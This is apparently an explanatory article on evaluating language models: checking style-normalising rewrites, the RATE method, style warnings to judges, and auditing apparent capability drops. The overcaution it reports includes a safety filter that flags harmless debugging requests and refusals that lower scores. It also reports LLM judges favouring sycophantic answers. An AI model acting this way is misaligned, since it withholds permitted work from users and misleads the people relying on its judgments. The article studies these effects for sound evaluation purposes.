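|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |

Rewording the rest of the passage made all four checkers much more lenient about the same error. In one case, DeepSeek labeled a change from "often" to "always" as minor and approved the passage. The checklist helped a lot, but it may also lead checkers to reject good rewrites. Kaliutau didn't test that properly, because the acceptable versions differed from the original only by a heading.

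Gemma had also written the reworded passages, but that may not explain its results, because it was the most lenient checker of the unchanged passages too. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) never has a model classify a text that it rewrote, and evaluators could adopt the same rule.

When a rewrite fails the check, the evaluator can ask the model for another. *Content vs. Form* (2026), a study of essay scores, sends the model the original and the faulty rewrite and tells it to preserve the meaning strictly. If the second rewrite also fails, a person should grade the original.

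### Rewriting twice to cancel side effects

Even a faithful rewriter makes unintended changes, such as correcting typos and tidying sentences. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that a plain request to rewrite personal narratives changed their style about as much as a request to improve them. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore measures these changes along with the intended one.

Reber and colleagues' method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), measures how strongly a grader responds to a feature such as length. If an answer is long, a model shortens it and then lengthens the short version. The evaluator compares the grader's scores for these two rewrites and ignores the original. Both rewrites have the rewriter's habits, so the effects of those habits should cancel.

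Let *S* be the grader's score and Re(*y*, *w*) a rewrite of answer *y*, where *w* is 1 for long and 0 for short. For each answer, the difference is

$$\delta = \begin{cases} S(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - S(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } y \text{ is long} \\ S(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - S(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if } y \text{ is short} \end{cases}$$

and the average of δ over all answers estimates the effect of length.

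Reber and colleagues tested this by measuring whether starting a film review with a vowel changes a reward model's score, which it shouldn't. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite wrongly suggests that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the estimate from RATE, which compares two rewrites, stayed close to zero.

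The proof that RATE is unbiased assumes that the rewriter's side effects are equally likely in both directions, and that they change the score by the same amount whether or not the answer has the feature. Typo correction probably meets the first assumption, but changes of content may not. Models tend to add facts when they lengthen an answer and drop facts when they shorten it, so RATE would count the value of those facts as an effect of length.

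The second rewrite can also have an effect of its own. When Belem and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrase medical sentences repeatedly, the share that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. If the second rewrite adds *e* points to a score, it raises δ by *e* for long originals and lowers it by *e* for short ones. These changes cancel only if the data contain equal numbers of long and short originals.

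RATE found much smaller effects of length on the scores of real reward models than a simple comparison of long and short responses did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the reported length bias of these models may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) later used RATE to compare four reward models and three LLM judges with people, using 100 pairs of answers for each of five features. The LLM judges chose the more sycophantic answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. For lists and similar structure, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of pairs, because people liked structure too.

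Their example for length shows the problem with added facts, because the longer version of an answer about exercise also mentions jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and cortisol levels.

*LIBERTy* (2026) objects more broadly that when a language model rewrites a text to change one feature, its edits reflect its own assumptions about what else should change. Explanations based on such edits failed on a benchmark that generates its comparison texts from a known causal process. *Compared to What?* (2026) proposes a useful control, testing whether the edit's effect is larger than that of harmless rewording. For length, an evaluator could reword answers without changing their length and see how much the scores move.

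RATE estimates a grader's average sensitivity and doesn't correct individual grades, but style normalization should follow the same principle by rewriting both models' answers. If an evaluator rewrites model A's answers and leaves model B's alone because they are already plain, model A gets credit for the rewriter's tidying.

### Telling the judge to ignore style

An instruction to ignore style costs almost nothing and can't damage an answer. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* tested such instructions on sets of 500 pairs in which the wrong answer had the more attractive style. The ordinary prompt already told the judge to focus on correctness. The warning also named the style feature and said that it was no sign of a correct answer. The table shows how often the judge chose the right answer, without and with the warning:

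| Style of the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 94.0% → 95.2% | 95.0% → 94.4% | 76.4% → 75.4% |
| Professional formatting | 97.6% → 96.8% | 95.2% → 94.6% | 91.2% → 90.8% |
| Confident wording | 99.0% → 99.0% | 92.4% → 96.0% | 92.8% → 96.4% |
| Invented academic citations | 78.8% → 90.6% | 71.2% → 82.8% | 51.0% → 74.8% |

Warnings about length and formatting made almost no difference. Claude had little room to improve, but Gemma chose the wrong answer in nearly a quarter of the length pairs and the warning didn't help. Asking Gemma to review its own verdict for length bias raised its accuracy to 91.6%, although part of that gain may come from checking the mathematics again. The study doesn't report accuracy on the same pairs before the style changes, so it is unclear how many of the errors were due to style.

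The large gains for citations may be misleading. The wrong answer always had the citations, so a judge that started marking down every cited answer would also score higher. A fairer test would give the citations to the right answer in half the pairs.

Stripping markup by rule and telling the judge to ignore style both cost little, and evaluators can use them together. Unrestricted rewriting is also inexpensive (Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice), but checking the rewrites takes much more work. Rewriting makes the most sense when length or tone is the problem and the answers are short enough to check.

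### When style is part of the task

Normalization is wrong in principle when the test is meant to measure something that normalization removes. If a user asks for a table, valid JSON or an explanation for a ten-year-old, the form of the answer is part of the request. In Python, indentation determines what a program does, so removing it can break correct code.

Clarity is harder to separate from correctness. If an explanation is so muddled that a reader can't tell which answer it gives, a rewriter that clarifies it supplies part of the answer itself. The prompt should therefore tell the rewriter to leave ambiguous statements ambiguous.

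An evaluator who scores facts and presentation separately can grade the facts from the rewritten text and the presentation from the original.

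## How can one tell whether a capability drop is a grading artifact?

In July 2023, GPT-4 seemed to have become much worse within three months. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the versions that OpenAI released in March and June. The March version correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers and the June version only 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The share of programming problems that GPT-4 solved fell from 52% to 10%. Some news reports concluded that ChatGPT was getting stupider.

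Neither result was good evidence of lost ability. The grader rejected correct code in the programming test, while in the prime number test it was right about every answer, but the questions could not measure what they were supposed to.

### GPT-4's code and the three backquotes

Chen and colleagues asked for "the code only" and sent each response unedited to LeetCode, a website that tests programs automatically. The June version usually put three backquotes and the word "python" before its program and three more backquotes after it. Chat windows use these marks to display code neatly, but they aren't valid Python, so LeetCode rejected the program even if the code between them was correct. AI as Normal Technology objected that this penalized the model for trying to be helpful and didn't test whether its code was correct.

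In a later version of the paper, Chen and colleagues removed the surrounding text and ran the programs again:

| Model | March, as written | March, code only | June, as written | June, code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 52% | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22% | 46% | 2% | 48% |

There were 50 problems, so GPT-4's count of correct programs rose from 26 to 35 instead of falling to 5. With so few problems, the rise could be partly chance, but there is no sign of a fall.

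The backquotes, like missing hash signs in an arithmetic answer, are not evidence about the ability being tested. Chen and colleagues still call the change a problem because the June version ignored the instruction about format.

Formatting can also create an apparent improvement. On questions that require several searches of Wikipedia, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8% over the same three months. The search software accepted only responses in a fixed form. In Chen and colleagues' example, the March version found the right answer but did not use that form, so some of the apparent progress was probably an artifact.

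### The prime numbers and the missing composites

All 500 numbers in the first version of the prime test were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering yes and 0% by always answering no.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology, therefore tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes greater than 30. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. The default guess had changed from yes to no, and neither version could do the task. Showing this required different questions, because regrading the saved answers would only have confirmed that every "no" to a prime number was wrong.

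The later version of the paper uses 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still falls, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, and the June model labels nearly 99% of the numbers composite. But 84% looks much better than guessing, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's verdict on the March model.

The choice of composites may explain most of the difference. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called these composite and everything else prime would score about 84%. The match with GPT-4's score doesn't prove that the model worked this way. Chen and colleagues read eight of its March responses and found the logic mostly sound. Narayanan and Kapoor had noticed, however, that the model would list the possible divisors and then skip the divisions.

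What clearly changed was how much the model wrote. Asked to think step by step, the March version produced 638 characters on average and the June version about four, just enough for a yes or no. A second task points the same way. The models had to count the "happy" numbers in a short range (a number is happy if replacing it by the sum of its squared digits, again and again, eventually gives 1):

| GPT-4 on happy numbers | March | June |
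|---|---|---|
| Asked to think step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Not asked | 27.0% | 32.0% |

When the prompt didn't ask for working, the June version did slightly better than the March one. The large fall appears only where the March version wrote out its steps and the June version didn't. This is good evidence that the model's behaviour changed, but it doesn't show how well the June version would have done if it had written out its steps, because Chen and colleagues didn't get it to do so.

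### A language gap that came mostly from the test

Faults in the grading or the test can also create a gap between a model's scores in two languages. MGSM consists of 250 school word problems in English, each translated into ten other languages, so the arithmetic is the same in every language. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* that GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English but only 80.0% in French. Other models also did badly in French and well in Russian, which made the researchers suspect the test.

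One fault was in the parser, which came from a public notebook. It deleted commas and treated a full stop as a decimal point, so it read "2.000", a French response meaning two thousand, as 2. It also didn't convert Bengali numerals, which some models used to answer Bengali questions. The other fault was in the translations. One German question asked how many girls were in the girl scouts, while the English version asked how many were not.

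Peter and colleagues corrected each fault separately and then both together:

| Model and language | Original score | New parser only | New questions only | Both | Gap to English, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 80.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 98.4% | 17.6 → 1.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, German | 93.6% | 93.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 4.0 → −0.4 points |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2% | 86.4% | 44.0% | 91.2% | 53.2 → 8.8 points |
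| gpt-oss-20b, Swahili | 75.6% | 76.8% | 79.6% | 81.2% | 22.0 → 18.4 points |

About half of GPT-5's French gap came from the parser and half from the translation. Gemini's German gap came entirely from the questions, and most of Gemma's Bengali gap came from the numerals. But gpt-oss-20b does seem worse at these problems in Swahili, since neither correction helped much.

Only the part of the drop caused by the parser is a grading artifact. A model that correctly solves a mistranslated problem is marked wrong because the reference answer is for a different problem. This is closer to the fault in the prime number test.

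The corrected questions may also make the remaining gap look too small. Peter and colleagues looked for translated questions that most strong models failed, had Gemini retranslate them, and repeated this or reworded the question until models could solve it. This finds bad translations efficiently, but it would also remove well-translated questions that models failed because they understood the language less well. The gain from the new parser doesn't have this problem.

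Later multilingual tests take account of parsing errors. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reads commas and full stops by each language's conventions. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) examines why eight models lost more accuracy in Dravidian languages than in Indo-Aryan ones, and recalculates the gap under several rules for answers that the software couldn't read. When those answers are left out, the gap remains for seven of the eight models but is at most 4.5 points. About two thirds of Aya-Vision-8B's 13.2-point gap depends on which rule is used.

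### A drop that survived regrading

Sometimes better grading removes only part of a drop. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured how accuracy changes when a prompt asks for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX instead of ordinary text. They first graded answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with a parser that also tried to match equivalent expressions. The parser missed correct answers much more often in the structured formats, so they had an LLM judge regrade the responses using the reference answers.

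The average drop shrank from 10.1 to 6.6 points. Their counts for one group of ten models, which were asked for a format but not forced to produce it, show how uneven the parser's errors were:

| Format | Correct answers that only the judge accepted | Drop from ordinary text, parser | Drop from ordinary text, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 3.3% of responses | – | – |
| JSON | 4.4% | 5.9 points | 4.8 points |
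| XML | 4.9% | 5.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Markdown | 10.5% | 8.4 points | 1.2 points |
| LaTeX | 5.8% | 6.4 points | 3.9 points |

Markdown appeared to cause the largest drop when the parser graded the answers, but it caused the smallest when the judge did, and almost all of its original drop was an artifact. Most of the drop for JSON remained under the judge.

A lenient judge could have hidden wrong answers, but it overruled the parser's passes in only about 0.1% of cases. Lee and colleagues also found drops on two multiple-choice tests, where the answer letter is easy to extract and no judge was used. After regrading, the loss on MATH-500 was statistically significant in 40 of 48 combinations of open-weight model, format and decoding method.

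The models could still do the mathematics. When the six open-weight models answered in ordinary text first and converted the answer in a second step, their average changes on MATH-500 ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 3, instead of losses of 5 to 10 points. Three of the four commercial models lost little or nothing even without the second step, unless software forced them into an unfamiliar format.

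Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, reached a similar result and isolated another cause, the limit on response length. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 88.7% of a set of hard mathematics problems in ordinary prose but 52.5% when it had to fill in a long JSON form. The software had cut off 49% of the JSON responses at 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored 84.0% on the JSON version, so the shorter limit explained most of the drop.

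Cut-off responses explained none of GPT-4o-mini's drop from 62.3% to 34.3%, since none of its responses were cut off. Raising the length limit hardly helped. Letting the model reason freely before it filled in the form recovered 87% of the loss.

Fan reports that the parser found an answer in every usable response, but this is weak evidence because the parser fell back on the last number in the text. A better check is Fan's classification of 81 problems that models solved in prose but not in JSON. The parser had not misread a correct answer in any of them. The model had left out part of the reasoning in 30, made an arithmetic error in 22, and taken a wrong approach in 21. The other eight were premature answers or nonsense.

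### A procedure for checking a drop

These cases suggest starting with the checks that take the least effort. The same approach applies to a new model version, a new prompt or a new language.

1. Keep the raw responses, along with the prompts, settings, stop reasons and logs. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch, describes why the logs matter. When a safety filter flagged a question for Claude Fable 5, the program Claude Code passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch only in a separate log entry. Anyone who had saved just the answers would have credited Opus's work to Fable.

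2. Compare the same questions. In April 2026, a widely shared post said that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on a test called BridgeBench. As Okoth (2026) reports in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*, the first run had 6 tasks and the second had 30. On the six shared tasks, the score went from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of a single response. If the old model or prompt is still available, it should run again alongside the new one. Fan repeated one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tests later and got 60% and 63% instead of 93%, which Fan attributes to changes in the service.

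3. Regrade both runs with a different kind of grader, for example a judge with the reference answer if the first grader was a parser. The two graders will make different mistakes, so their disagreements show where to look. If they disagree much more often on one run than on the other, as they did for Markdown, the original comparison is suspect.

4. Have people read a random sample of passes and failures from both runs, without knowing which run a response came from or how the grader marked it. Reading only the new failures would find the grader's mistakes but not how many of them it was already making.

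5. Count refusals, empty responses and responses cut off by a length limit separately from wrong answers. Fable 5 scored 93.18% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond when Opus answered the ones it refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Neither figure measures what Fable 5 itself knew.

6. Run both conditions again with a neutral request about format, such as "Show your working, then give the final answer on the last line." The request should leave room for reasoning.

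7. Apply a paired statistical test to whatever difference remains.

It also helps to check which kinds of task the model did worse on. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and released it again in July 2026 with an additional safety filter. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports a fall of about 10 points on a software test. The score for connecting systems fell by 2 points, while the score for finding faults from monitoring data fell by 19.3. On a separate set of 480 office tasks, the model solved 243, down from 246. A general loss of ability would probably have been more even. Mercor blames the filter, which flags harmless debugging requests and sends them to Opus 4.8. Counting the flagged requests in each category would test that explanation.

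### Splitting a 12-point drop

To see how the audit divides up a drop, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions before and after an update, and its score falls from 800 to 680. Reviewers read all 520 responses that the grader failed across the two runs, plus a random 200 of the passes from each run. They find 10 correct answers among the failures from before the update and 50 among those from after it. Thirty of the later failures are refusals. All the passes they read are correct.

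| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked correct | 800 | 680 | −120 |
| Correct but marked wrong | 10 | 50 | +40 |
| Really correct | 810 | 730 | −80 |
| Refused | 0 | 30 | +30 |
| Really wrong | 190 | 240 | +50 |

Write *F* for correct answers marked wrong, *R* for refusals, *W* for wrong answers, *G* for wrong answers marked correct and *N* for the number of questions. If Δ stands for the change from before to after, then

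$$\text{fall in score} = \frac{\Delta F + \Delta R + \Delta W - \Delta G}{N} = \frac{40 + 30 + 50 - 0}{1{,}000} = 12\%$$

So 4 points of the 12-point drop come from grading errors, 3 from refusals and 5 from additional wrong answers. Without the audit of the first run, the evaluator would have attributed 5 points to grading errors, because all 50 grading mistakes would have counted toward the drop, including the 10 that were already present in the first run.

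The split is approximate. Even if a sample of 200 passes contains no errors, up to about 1.5% of all passes could still be wrong, which is 12 answers before the update and 10 after it. If one run had that many wrong passes and the other had none, the share of grading error would change by about a point.

Reading only some of the failures adds uncertainty. If the reviewers had read 100 of the 320 later failures, they would have found about 16 correct answers. The estimate for all 320 would then be around 50, with a plausible range of 30 to 70, so grading error could account for 2 to 6 points. In a set this small, reading every failure is worthwhile.

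### Following each question from one run to the next

As with the bounds on refusals, the totals don't show how many of the 30 refused questions the model could have answered. Its earlier answers to the same questions help:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Refused after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 690 | 96 | 24 | 810 |
| Wrong before | 40 | 144 | 6 | 190 |
| Total | 730 | 240 | 30 | 1,000 |

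In this version of the example, the model had correctly answered 24 of the 30 questions it now refuses. Refusals therefore account for 2.4 points of the drop, and the questions it answered both times account for 5.6. If it had answered all 30 incorrectly before, the totals in the earlier table would be the same, but refusals would account for none of the drop.

The paired test uses the 970 questions that the model answered in both runs. It went from right to wrong on 96 of them and from wrong to right on 40. McNemar's test ignores the questions on which nothing changed. If the update made no difference, a question that changed would be equally likely to go either way, so we would expect about 68 in each direction. With *b* losses and *c* gains, the test calculates

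$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}} = \frac{96 - 40}{\sqrt{136}} \approx 4.8$$

Chance alone would produce a value this far from zero about twice in a million tries. The calculation has to use the corrected verdicts, because with the original ones the grader's 40 extra mistakes would count as losses and make the result look even stronger.

Real comparisons usually have this mixture of losses and gains. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared language models with versions that had learned to process images. On 541 prompts that test whether a model follows exact instructions, Qwen3-VL failed 56 that the original model had passed and passed 27 that the original had failed. The difference gives a *z* of 3.2 and is very unlikely to be due to chance. InternVL3.5 lost 43 and gained 33, for a *z* of 1.1, so its net loss of 1.8 percentage points could easily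 be due to chance.

*MGSM-Pro* (2026) applies the same test to models that reason in the language of the question instead of English and finds significant losses for Swahili, Yoruba, Igbo and Amharic.

A small net change in accuracy can hide many changed answers. On questions from a US medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4% between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some answers would change even without an update, since models vary from run to run, and running each version several times shows how many.

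A significant result makes chance an unlikely explanation for the remaining difference, but it doesn't show whether the model has lost the ability or just doesn't use it.

### What the last five points could be

The 50 additional wrong answers in the example are really wrong, but the model may still be able to answer many of those questions correctly.

The model may now write out less of its working, as GPT-4 did in June 2023, or it may be running with different settings. In early 2026, users complained that Claude had got worse at programming, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in its software. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort. A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. A new instruction limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and together with other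 prompt changes, this hurt the quality of the code. Anthropic measured the effect by removing instructions one at a time, and found a 3% drop on one evaluation.

The decline was real, but Anthropic says its developer API was unaffected. An evaluator who tested only the product would have seen lower scores, and regrading the answers would not have raised them. Anthropic's own tests missed the problem at first. It fixed all three faults by changing the software and the instructions, without retraining the model.

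The neutral retry in step 6 is the first test of such explanations. Suppose that with the new request, the model gets 812 right before the update and 800 after it. Nearly all the difference has gone, so most of the 50 wrong answers came from how the model responded to the original prompt. If the scores are 812 and 735, the request hasn't helped, and the evaluator can try more reasoning effort, a higher length limit or a few worked examples.

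Both versions need the same treatment on the same questions. Retrying only the 96 questions that the model newly got wrong would save money, but the result would be misleading. The model missed some of those by chance and would get them right on a second attempt even if the request did nothing, so the retry would seem to restore an ability that was never lost. A fair retry also includes the questions that the model newly got right, some of which it will now get wrong.

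A loss that persists through all these attempts is decent evidence that the model has lost ability, though another prompt might still recover the correct answers. The evidence is stronger if the older version does better under every prompt and setting, and if the losses appear across many questions that test the same skill.
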